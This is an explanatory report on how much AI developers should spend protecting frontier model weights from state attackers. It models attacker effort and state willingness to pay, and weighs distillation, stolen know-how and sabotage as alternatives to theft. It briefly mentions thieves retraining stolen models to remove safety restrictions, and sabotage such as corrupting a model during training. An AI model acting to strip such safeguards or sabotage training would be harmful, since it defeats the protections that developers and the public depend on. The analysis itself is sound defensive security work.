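# Security investment against state attackers who spend in proportion to the value of frontier AI weights

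## The problem of defending model weights against a state

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to any input. Only a few companies hold frontier weights, which are those of the most capable models of their time. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so they are an obvious target for espionage, and the most capable thieves are governments with large intelligence services. A state can decide how hard to try based on the value of the weights and the strength of the defences, so the defender's spending and the attacker's effort depend on each other. Economists' simplest method for deciding how much to spend on protecting an asset leaves this out, because it treats the threat as given, much as a town treats the risk of a flood when it builds a levee.

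### Weights and the finality of theft

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that they deserve more protection than a model's other components because they condense everything that went into training: computing power, data and improvements in method. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Anyone reproducing such weights independently has to pay for all those inputs. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the structure that the weights fill), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights themselves.

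A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a company can change a stolen password, because the copy works as well as the original and runs on the thief's own machines. The developer also cannot monitor the copy's users or cut them off. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, compares the theft of weights with the theft of training techniques. Stolen weights give their holder a working model at once, with no further research. A stolen technique helps only an actor with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every later model.

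A state needs to steal a model's weights only once, since a second copy of the same file adds little. After the first theft, any further spending on guarding that model against that state is wasted. The defender therefore cares about the chance that at least one attempt ever succeeds.

A rival company would value stolen weights mainly for the money they could earn or save, but states have other motives. RAND distinguishes the long-standing commercial reason for protecting models from a newer one, that future models may matter for national security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage and intensify the race between rivals. A government might accept a large financial loss on an operation that closed such a gap. Most of the damage would also fall on others rather than the company that was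 robbed, so a developer that protects only its own revenue will spend too little from its country's point of view.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it described other breaches at AI companies. RAND had earlier counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to a state.

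Since then, concern in Congress has grown faster than the evidence. On 29 April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and how the company watched for insider threats, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

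At the end of September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for an account of their defences. Reuters obtained the letters, and its reporter Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the agency's French version of the story, that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. The companies did not immediately reply.

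American companies do report many cases of extraction, also called distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction produces an imitation of a model without taking its weights. It is relevant to weight theft mainly as a substitute, because a state that can get much of what it wants through extraction has less reason to pay for a break-in.

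The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful theft had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. An observer who initially put the probability of theft at 50% should then lower it to about 44%. A breach rate therefore can't be estimated from the public record alone, and any estimate has to rely on assumptions about attackers and defences.

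### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Most later work takes its terms for those assumptions from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table summarizes the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical source |
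|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
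| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access. The budgets for OC4 and OC5 cover only the specific operation. Attackers in both classes also use the state's existing infrastructure and legal cover, so a billion dollars is not the full cost of the resources behind an OC5 operation.

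The two upper classes can describe the same country. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The same government can therefore attack a company with $10 million or $1 billion, depending on how badly it wants what the company holds.

RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and at SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. RAND's claims are more cautious at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading institutions. For SL5, RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim that the system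 thwarts most top-priority operations, and it judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach that level.

These levels are based on interviews with about thirty experts and on known attack techniques, since nobody has measured breach rates at each level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A model that assigns a breach probability to SL4 or SL5 reduces that disagreement to a single number, so its results warrant caution.

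### The one-sided calculation

RAND leaves open how much security a developer ought to buy. The standard answer in security economics comes from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, restates it compactly. A defender stands to lose an amount L if a breach occurs. Without extra protection the breach happens with probability v. Spending z on protection lowers that probability to s(z, v), where s(0, v) = v. A defender who cares only about averages chooses z to minimise

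L · s(z, v) + z,

the expected loss plus the cost of protection. At the best choice the next dollar of protection saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Before that point more spending pays for itself, and past it the defender is overpaying.

A developer that would lose $1 billion from theft and faces a 10% chance of it has an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose protection follows one of the forms Lelarge discusses, s = v/(1 + az), where v is the initial chance of theft and s is the chance after spending z. If a is set so that the first $25 million halves the chance to 5%, that spending reduces the expected loss by $50 million. A second $25 million would lower the chance only to about 3.3% and save about another $17 million, less than it costs. The optimal spending is exactly $25 million.

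Lelarge also proves that if s is log-convex in z, the best budget never exceeds Lv/e, about 37% of the expected loss without protection. Log-convexity means roughly that each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let t be the best budget z\* divided by the expected loss that remains after it is spent. Log-convexity implies that the original expected loss Lv is at least e^t times the remaining one, so z\* is at most Lv · t · e^(−t). The bound follows because t · e^(−t) never exceeds 1/e. In the example, the limit is about $37 million.

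The calculation can imply that a defender who believes the target is nearly indefensible should spend nothing. With Gordon and Loeb's formula, s = v^(αz+1), where α measures how productive security spending is, the best budget falls to zero as v approaches one, because protection then costs more than it saves.

All of this assumes that the breach probability depends only on the defender's spending and the starting vulnerability. The formula has no term for what the attacker hopes to gain, how many times it tries or how it reacts to better defences. Lelarge's paper also models a game with many players, but they are all network users deciding whether to protect themselves from spreading malware. The assumption is reasonable for malware that hits machines indiscriminately and for RAND's OC1 attackers, because one company's spending barely changes how many attacks occur worldwide. An OC5 team,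 by contrast, tailors its work to a particular organisation.

### What changes when the attacker responds

If a state makes y independent attempts, each with chance s of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. Ten attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one success. RAND likewise warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation and that many operations raise the overall odds.

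The developer now spends its $25 million and halves the chance that an attempt succeeds to 5%. If the state still makes ten attempts, the chance of theft drops from 65% to 40%. For a loss of $1 billion, that reduction is worth $250 million, ten times what the developer spent. But if the state responds by making twenty attempts, the chance of theft is 64%. The reduction is then only about one percentage point, worth less than $10 million, so the developer would have been better off not spending the money.

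Simple algebra shows why the gain nearly vanishes. One attempt with a chance s of success fails with probability 1 − s. Two independent attempts at s/2 both fail with probability 1 − s + s²/4. The developer therefore gains only s²/4, which is a quarter of a percentage point for each original attempt when s is 10%.

The doubling to twenty attempts is an assumption, and the state would have to pay for it. The ten extra attempts raise its chance of success from 40% to 64%. If each costs $10 million, the top of RAND's OC4 range, they are worthwhile only for a state that values the weights above roughly $420 million. A state that values them less will make fewer attempts, and the developer's spending will then achieve much of the risk reduction estimated in the one-sided calculation. A state that values them far more may make well over twenty attempts. Real attempts are also not fully independent,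 since a state that fails by one route learns something about the next, and the defender may learn from the failure too.

A developer facing a state therefore needs to know how its budget should change when the attacker's effort rises with the value of the weights. It also needs to know whether any budget it can afford would deter the state by making theft so expensive or so unlikely to succeed that the state's best choice is not to attempt it. Answering either question requires an estimate of what the weights are worth to the state.

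## What frontier weights are worth to a state

A state that steals frontier weights can get a strong model sooner than it could build one, save the cost of training, use the model for military and intelligence work, and narrow a rival's lead. These gains overlap, so adding separate estimates of them would overstate the total. A state would also spend less than the total to steal the weights, because it could get part of the same benefit by other means.

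### The components of value

The time a state saves by stealing weights depends on how far behind it is. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cited expert estimates of seven to ten months. By these estimates, a stolen copy of the best American model would save Chinese developers less than a year. If a state valued each month at the frontier at $400 million (an invented figure), saving six to nine months would be worth $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion.

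An OC4 operation, RAND's class for the standard operations of leading state groups, takes about a year, which is longer than the lead Sacks described. By the time it succeeds, the state's own developers may have matched the model it was meant to steal. In practice the state is paying for access to whatever the targeted developer holds by then, which may include unreleased models.

Unreleased models may be the most valuable. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes a company's AI research five times faster. A state with a stolen copy could then do thirty months of research in six. Banerjee thinks this would make it much easier for a lagging country to leapfrog its rivals. The gain would probably be smaller than fivefold, because research also needs chips for experiments, which a stolen model does not supply. The original developer would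 have the same speed-up, so the theft would mostly stop the gap from widening.

The saving on training costs is easier to estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and they cite outside analysts who estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware and invested about $1.6 billion in servers in total. A thief saves part of the larger sum only if it would otherwise have spent that money. A state that wants its own developers to keep their skills will still buy the chips and train the next model, so it saves only the cost of one model.

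Military and intelligence services can use stolen weights in ways the developer would refuse to allow. The Cipher Brief's contributors note that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models, and they expect it to use stolen ones too, for example to find unknown flaws in software. Banerjee adds that a thief can retrain a model to remove its safety restrictions and then apply it to mass surveillance or weapons development. An intelligence service that runs its own copy of a model also avoids revealing its questions to the American company that developed it.

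The value of narrowing a rival's lead is the most uncertain component. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with a vastly more powerful system would threaten their survival. A government that believes this could justify almost any expense to obtain the weights, while one that expects to catch up within a year, and expects nothing decisive to happen before then, would value this component at close to zero. Two governments with the same information about a model could therefore value its weights very differently.

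### What reduces the value

Weights are useless without the computing power to run them. Serving a frontier model to millions of people takes a large stock of advanced chips, and Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could offer a stolen model at prices that compete with OpenAI's. A state short of chips might sell the weights instead. Banerjee guesses that other governments could pay more than $100 million for them, but he is not sure that they would.

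China has more chips than Russia but is still constrained. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. The chip shortage reduces the military value of stolen weights less than their commercial value, because searching for software flaws or translating intercepted messages takes far fewer chips than running a national consumer service. A thief could also use the stolen model to train smaller ones that need less computing power, which The Cipher Brief describes as a way around American export controls on chips.

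Weights also leave out most of the know-how used to produce them. Banerjee thinks a thief would learn the model's architecture and little else about how the company built it, unless the company had trained the model on its own internal documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the thief to learn slightly more, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. In either case, the stolen model becomes outdated. The thief can adapt it, but the developer goes on to build a better one with methods the thief doesn't have.

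A state can also download open models, whose weights are published for anyone to use, so stealing a model is worth only the difference between it and the best free one. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, drew praise for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. Axios reported that Stanford's AI Index found the American lead in quality largely gone, while other observers argued that test scores do not show that China has overcome its chip shortage.

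These estimates put the Chinese lag anywhere from close to nothing to about nine months, but they do not directly measure the lag of open models. China's strongest models may be private, as the security researcher Alex Stamos warned in the same article, and in that case open models are further behind than China is. That would make theft more attractive to a government with no strong developers of its own, whose only starting point is the best open model, but not to China, which could use its private models.

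A short lag between frontier and open models reduces the value of released models the most. Anyone can compare a released model with its open competitors, and its advantage over them may last only months. The value of an unreleased model is harder to estimate, since the state may not know what the model can do until after stealing it.

### Willingness to pay

Suppose a successful theft would bring the state a benefit B, after the cost of running the model. Suppose also that its best alternative would bring a net benefit N, which is what the alternative yields minus what it costs. N cannot fall below zero because the state can always do nothing. If the theft costs x, the state ends up with B − x by stealing and with N by taking the alternative. Stealing is the better choice only while B − x is greater than N, so the most that the state would pay is

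W = B − N.

As an illustration, suppose a theft would be worth $6 billion to the state, while distillation (training on the model's outputs) would yield $4 billion at a cost of $0.5 billion. Distillation would then net $3.5 billion, so the state would pay at most $2.5 billion for the theft. A defender who looked only at the $6 billion would overestimate the state's willingness to pay by a factor of more than two.

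Models of attack and defence usually include a term, G, for the attacker's gain. For a state with alternatives to theft, G should be the $2.5 billion, because that is what the state would lose if theft became impossible.

The same correction applies when success is uncertain. If an attempt has a 40% chance of success and the state can still distill after a failure, it can expect 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3.5 = $4.5 billion before paying for the attempt. Distilling from the start would give it $3.5 billion, so it would pay up to $1 billion for the attempt, which is 40% of the $2.5 billion difference between success and distillation.

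The answer changes if a failed attempt closes off distillation, for example because the American government responds by cutting the country's companies off from American models. The attempt is then worth 0.4 × 6 = $2.4 billion on average, less than the $3.5 billion from distillation, so the state would not try even if the operation were free. A free operation would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 58%.

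If a state already has the results of distillation, the $0.5 billion is spent, and theft would add only the difference between $6 billion and $4 billion. Its willingness to pay therefore falls to $2 billion. The same is true if private companies pay for the distillation and the state benefits for free.

### Distillation

American officials believe that distillation on this scale is already happening. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) through millions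 of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from and premium subscriptions that teams of developers share to save money. They conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and that it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

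If the agencies are right, the net benefit of distillation is large, and stealing the weights would be worth much less to China than the full value of the model. But the advisory doesn't estimate the months or dollars saved, and some of its details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It is more certain that distillation helped than how much it helped. The example's assumption that distillation yields two-thirds of the value of theft is not based on any measurement.

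Distillation works only on models that a developer lets outsiders use, such as Opus 4.8, which the agencies report Z.AI had distilled by mid-2026. When developers hold back their strongest systems, as the American government was considering for two Anthropic models in June 2026, theft becomes more attractive because outsiders cannot distil those systems.

Developers can also make distillation less rewarding for models they release. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's measures. A provider can limit the depth of reasoning in its answers, vary the answers, or quietly send suspected operators to a weaker model. It can also check identities more strictly and look for accounts that run around the clock.

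All of these measures raise W, the state's willingness to pay for theft. As long as distillation is the best alternative, every dollar they cut from its net benefit adds a dollar to W. If they reduced the yield from $4 billion to $3 billion and raised the cost from $0.5 billion to $1 billion, the net benefit would fall from $3.5 billion to $2 billion, and the state would pay up to $4 billion for the weights. If distillation became impossible and the state had no other option, it would pay up to the full $6 billion.

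### Stealing or hiring know-how

For a state that cannot distil, one of the most important options is to acquire the methods the developer used to build its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights. They report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer whose methods are a year ahead of its competitors' therefore needs only about a third as much computing power to reach the same performance.

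On that trend, a lead of six to nine months would be equivalent to having 1.7 to 2.2 times as much computing power if it came entirely from better methods. A state that stole all of those methods could get about twice as much from the chips it already has. That is an upper estimate, because some of the methods would soon become public or its own researchers would soon discover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a method's shelf life, meaning how long it remains an advantage, to range from weeks to years.

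Know-how is also hard to guard. A few sentences can convey an important idea, whereas weights are large files that a company can keep on a small number of servers. RAND consulted twenty experts, including at a workshop in May 2025. They ranked recruitment, elicitation and careless conversation among the greatest dangers, and judged some routes, such as exploiting former employees, feasible even for amateurs. A competitor can also get much of this knowledge legally by hiring the people who have it.

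The researchers think companies can put the lower levels of protection in place without much disruption. Protection against leading state groups would require isolated facilities, restrictions on travel and communication, and limits on which colleagues can discuss their work with each other. Some experts at the workshop doubted that the security justified these measures. A developer may therefore find it easier to protect its weights than to close off this alternative.

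Suppose, again for illustration, that stealing know-how or hiring people who have it would be worth $2 billion to the state and cost $0.5 billion. The table shows how much the state would pay for the weights as it loses its alternatives.

| Situation | Best alternative | Its net benefit | Most the state would pay for theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation works freely | Distillation | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
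| Countermeasures weaken distillation | Distillation | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Distillation is impossible | Know-how | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Distillation is impossible and know-how is secure | None | 0 | $6 billion |

Now suppose that stealing the weights would cost the state $3 billion and would certainly succeed. If nothing blocks distillation, the state distils, because distillation nets it $3.5 billion and theft nets it $3 billion. If developers block distillation completely but don't improve the security of the weights, the state steals them and ends up only $0.5 billion worse off than if it had distilled. Blocking distillation protects the developer in this example only if better security also raises the cost of theft above $4.5 billion.

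Distillation still needs a defence because it does harm of its own, but a developer has to plan the two defences together. The agencies' advisory treats distillation as a separate problem and mainly recommends detecting it, reducing what is gained from it and sharing information about it.

Unlike distillation, know-how can raise the value of weights as well as replace them, which complicates the formula. A stolen model slowly falls behind unless the state also has the developer's methods, which would let it improve the model and build its successor. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets already. For such a state, B would be the combined value of the weights and the methods, which is larger than the value of the weights alone, and know-how would no longer be a separate alternative.

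### Sabotage

Sabotage can reduce a rival's lead, but it gives a state none of the direct benefits of a strong model. For a government that cares mostly about that lead, sabotage may still be a close substitute for stealing the weights.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage of rival AI projects to become common. In their account, if one country's project seemed likely to give it a monopoly on a vastly more powerful AI, its rivals would disable the project first, and the fear of such attacks would discourage every country from trying. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out the possible steps, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model during training to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

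Sabotage also addresses the risk that a rival loses control of its AI, which theft does not. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists this as one of two threats a rival's project poses to other states. The other is that the rival uses a powerful AI against them. Stealing a copy can help a state with that threat by giving it a comparable system, but the original system would still be running, so the risk of losing control would remain. A government worried mainly about loss of control would put a low value on stealing the weights and a high value on stopping the project.

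The two activities require much of the same groundwork. Before a state can choose when to sabotage a rival's project, it needs to know what the rival is building and how far it has got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the arrangement would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. An agent inside a developer, or access to its network, could serve either purpose, so a defender who finds an intruder may not be able to tell which one the state intended.

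Better security would therefore reduce both theft and covert sabotage, which is the basis of an objection to the whole scheme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable large, possibly state-backed projects would be to cyberattack. It argues that if they became very resistant to cyberattack and other forms of sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. On this view, making covert operations too expensive would push a frightened rival towards open force.

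The objection depends on how frightened the rival is. Bombing a data centre invites military retaliation, and a state that wants the weights for commercial or ordinary intelligence reasons would lose far more in a war than it gained. It would go back to distilling or recruiting. The danger of bombing comes from a government that expects to lose its security altogether, and that government might also place a very high value on stealing the weights.

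A state can combine sabotage with distillation because the two supply different things, so N should be the net benefit of the best combination. If sabotage added a net $0.5 billion to the $3.5 billion from distillation, the state would pay at most $2 billion for the weights. A risk of serious retaliation would reduce or remove the net benefit from sabotage.

### What states have spent: Project Azorian

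No public record shows what any government has budgeted for stealing weights, but cost estimates exist for some older intelligence operations. One of the most expensive was Project Azorian, the CIA's attempt to raise a Soviet missile submarine that sank in the Pacific in 1968. The wreck lay more than 16,000 feet down, and the CIA built a ship for the job, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, under the cover of a deep-sea mining venture. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010), which introduces the CIA's declassified history of the project, reports later estimates of up to $500 million in 1974 dollars, or more than $3 billion at today's prices. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, gives a higher figure of about $800 million without stating its source.

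The project therefore cost several times the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation, and somewhat more than the $2.5 billion in the example. At least one state has spent that much on a single target it badly wanted.

Senior officials at first gave the operation only a 10% chance of success. The CIA spent the money in stages as the engineering progressed, so it did not have to commit the full $500 million at those odds. If it had, a risk-neutral government would have needed to value success at $5 billion or more in 1974 dollars to go ahead. When President Nixon approved the recovery in June 1974, the ship already existed, and he had to weigh only the remaining expense and the diplomatic risk against the value of success. An intelligence service that has already paid for access to a developer's network is in a similar position. It will carry on as long as the remaining cost is below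 the value of the weights, whatever it has spent before.

American officials disagreed about what the submarine was worth. In 1972 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy secretary of defence and the heads of the Navy and the Defense Intelligence Agency recommended cancelling the project. They cited the cost and the political risk, and thought the intelligence would probably be less valuable than the CIA believed. Nixon overruled them. Two years later the United States Intelligence Board, under the CIA's director William Colby, judged that the submarine would provide information of great importance to national defence, but its evaluation assumed the mission would succeed.

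The mission mostly failed. Part of the submarine broke away as the ship lifted it, and the missile and possibly some of the code equipment fell back to the sea floor. In *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, a review in the CIA's own journal, Robarge (2012) accepts that the project failed at its primary aim. The CIA wanted to try again, but the press exposed the operation in 1975. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger (1975) relayed a committee's recommendation to end the second attempt. The committee had considered postponing it but decided that the Soviet position was unlikely to change.

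Azorian resembles the theft of weights in that a state sought a single prize for strategic reasons and accepted poor odds. The comparison is weaker on cost, because the CIA's main obstacle was the depth of the ocean and no defender was making the recovery harder. The Soviet Union had received an anonymous warning but, as Robarge recounts, evidently did not act on it because the operation seemed technically impossible. A developer can make theft more expensive every year, but it would repeat the Soviet Union's mistake if it assumed that nobody would pay that much.

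Azorian is also an imperfect example of the willingness-to-pay formula. Critics argue that the Navy could have inspected the wreck more cheaply with a deep-sea submersible, and that officials never examined this option properly. If the critics are right, the United States overpaid. Real governments may neglect alternatives that a rational state would use, and so spend more than the formula predicts.

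### What states have gained: East German espionage

The best evidence on the returns to industrial espionage comes from East Germany. A surviving database records what the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, the East German secret police, received from abroad between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (*Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, 2017) used its 189,725 entries to measure the flow of stolen information into each industry. They tested whether industries that received more of it caught up faster with West Germany in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

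The economists found that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of stolen information to an East German industry narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points. Industries that stole more may have been improving for other reasons, so they also looked at changes in the flow that came from the informants themselves, such as the sudden loss of a source, and found a somewhat larger effect. There was no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if the stolen information went only to the East.

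The total effect is less certain. In the 2017 version, the average productivity gap in 1989 was 189% and would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, an effect the economists called modest. If a 189% gap means that West German productivity was 2.89 times East German productivity, 6.3 points is only about 2% of that ratio. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the published version, estimated that the East-to-West productivity ratio would have been 13.3% lower without espionage. Both versions found that espionage helped East Germany, but the estimated size of the benefit depends heavily on the method.

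The programme was cheap by comparison. The Stasi's department for scientific and technical espionage had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cites an earlier working paper by the same economists for a cost of €11 million and a gain of €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. That ratio is uncertain because the estimates changed so much between versions. It is also an average over the whole programme, and a few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, so doubling the budget would not have doubled the gain.

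Even a much smaller return would show that East Germany spent far less than the information was worth to it. It could spend so little because informants in West German companies were cheap. A state's past spending on espionage is therefore a poor guide to what it would spend if the target became harder to reach. Azorian, where the target was expensive to reach, is a better guide to the upper end of what a state would spend.

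Like China today, East Germany faced Western restrictions on its imports of advanced technology, and it relied more on espionage as those restrictions tightened. The gains were largest in industries where its technology was already close to West Germany's, which suggests that the states with the strongest AI developers of their own would get the most from a stolen model. In electronics, the 2017 paper estimated that the gap with West Germany would have been 562% without espionage, rather than 416%.

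However, the stolen material was quite different from a set of weights. It arrived over twenty years in thousands of separate documents that East German engineers had to understand and apply, so the study is better evidence of the value of stolen know-how than of weights. Weights work immediately and become outdated quickly, and none of the East German figures can be converted into a price for them.

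Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that this made the programme a failure, but Glitz and Meyersson disagree, because the productivity gains remained after they took the whole flow of information into account. A state that relied on stolen weights might similarly neglect the skills it would need to build the next model, and it should subtract that loss from B when valuing the theft.

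## How attacker effort responds to value and to defence

A state that would pay up to $2.5 billion for a model's weights will not necessarily spend that much. If the weights are poorly guarded, it can steal them for far less, and if they are nearly impossible to steal, it does better to spend nothing. Ebel and Mitra (2022) present a simple model of this in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. They keep the defender from Gordon and Loeb's one-sided calculation and add an attacker who chooses its effort after the defender has improved its security. The idea goes back to a Cold War model that RAND analysts posed around 1951, in which the attacker's attempts were weapons sent against a defended target.

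### The attacker's calculation

Suppose a state makes y attempts, each of which costs c and succeeds with chance s. It gains G if any attempt succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^y, and it pays for every attempt whether or not it works. Its expected net gain is

G · [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c · y.

G is the state's willingness to pay, which already allows for alternatives such as distillation.

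An extra attempt helps only if all the others fail, so each one is worth less than the one before. The state should keep adding attempts until the next one is worth no more than it costs. The algebra is easier with λ = −ln(1 − s), which is almost equal to s when s is small (0.0513 for a chance of 5%). The probability that every attempt fails is then e^(−λy), and the last attempt just pays for itself when

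G · λ · e^(−λy) = c.

Solving this for y gives the best number of attempts. Substituting it back gives the chance of theft:

y\* = ln(Gλ/c) / λ

chance of theft = 1 − c/(Gλ).

Suppose again that each attempt costs $10 million and succeeds 5% of the time. A state that values the weights at $1 billion makes about 32 attempts, spends about $319 million and has about an 80% chance of getting the weights. If it values them at $10 billion, it makes about 77 attempts, spends about $768 million and has about a 98% chance.

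Against a fixed defence, a state's spending rises more slowly than the value of the weights, G. Here G is ten times larger, but the state spends only 2.4 times as much. At these odds, every tenfold increase in G adds about 45 attempts, whatever its starting value.

This makes the forecast fairly insensitive to errors in G. In the distillation example, the state would pay $2.5 billion for weights worth $6 billion to it in total. A defender who mistakenly used the larger figure would predict 67 attempts instead of 50, and a 97% chance of theft instead of 92%. An error in s, the chance that each attempt succeeds, matters more. If s were actually 1% rather than 5%, the same state would succeed only about 60% of the time.

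### The threshold and the price of deterrence

The formula for y\* gives a positive number only if Gλ is greater than c. Otherwise even the first attempt costs more than it is worth, and the state does not attack. The threshold is

s = 1 − e^(−c/G),

which is very close to c/G when the gain is much larger than the cost of an attempt. At $10 million per attempt, a state that values the weights at $1 billion gives up once the chance of success falls to about 1%. A state that values them at $10 billion gives up only at about 0.1%.

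Ebel and Mitra call the defensive effort needed to lower s to this threshold the price of deterrence, though strictly the price is that effort multiplied by its unit cost. The price depends on G and c, which set the threshold, on the system's initial vulnerability, and on how quickly spending reduces that vulnerability.

The developer in the one-sided example started with a 10% chance of theft, and its first $25 million halved that chance. With the same figures and a single attempt by a state with G at $1 billion, the developer would have to spend about $226 million to reach the threshold, nine times the recommended amount in the one-sided example.

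### Why effort rises before it falls

The table shows how the state responds as this developer spends more. G is $1 billion and c is $10 million throughout.

| Developer's spending | Chance per attempt | Attempts | State's spending | Chance of theft | State's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22 | $224 million | 91% | $682 million |
| $25 million | 5% | 32 | $319 million | 80% | $486 million |
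| $68 million | 2.7% | 37 | $368 million | 63% | $264 million |
| $100 million | 2% | 35 | $348 million | 51% | $157 million |
| $183 million | 1.2% | 16 | $156 million | 17% | $16 million |
| $226 million | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Better defence has two opposing effects on the state's effort. The state needs more attempts to reach any given chance of success, which raises its effort, but each attempt is less likely to succeed, which lowers it. The first effect is stronger when the defence is weak. At a 50% chance per attempt, for example, six attempts give the state about a 98% chance of at least one success, so it has little reason to make more. As s falls towards the threshold, the second effect outweighs the first, and effort drops to zero.

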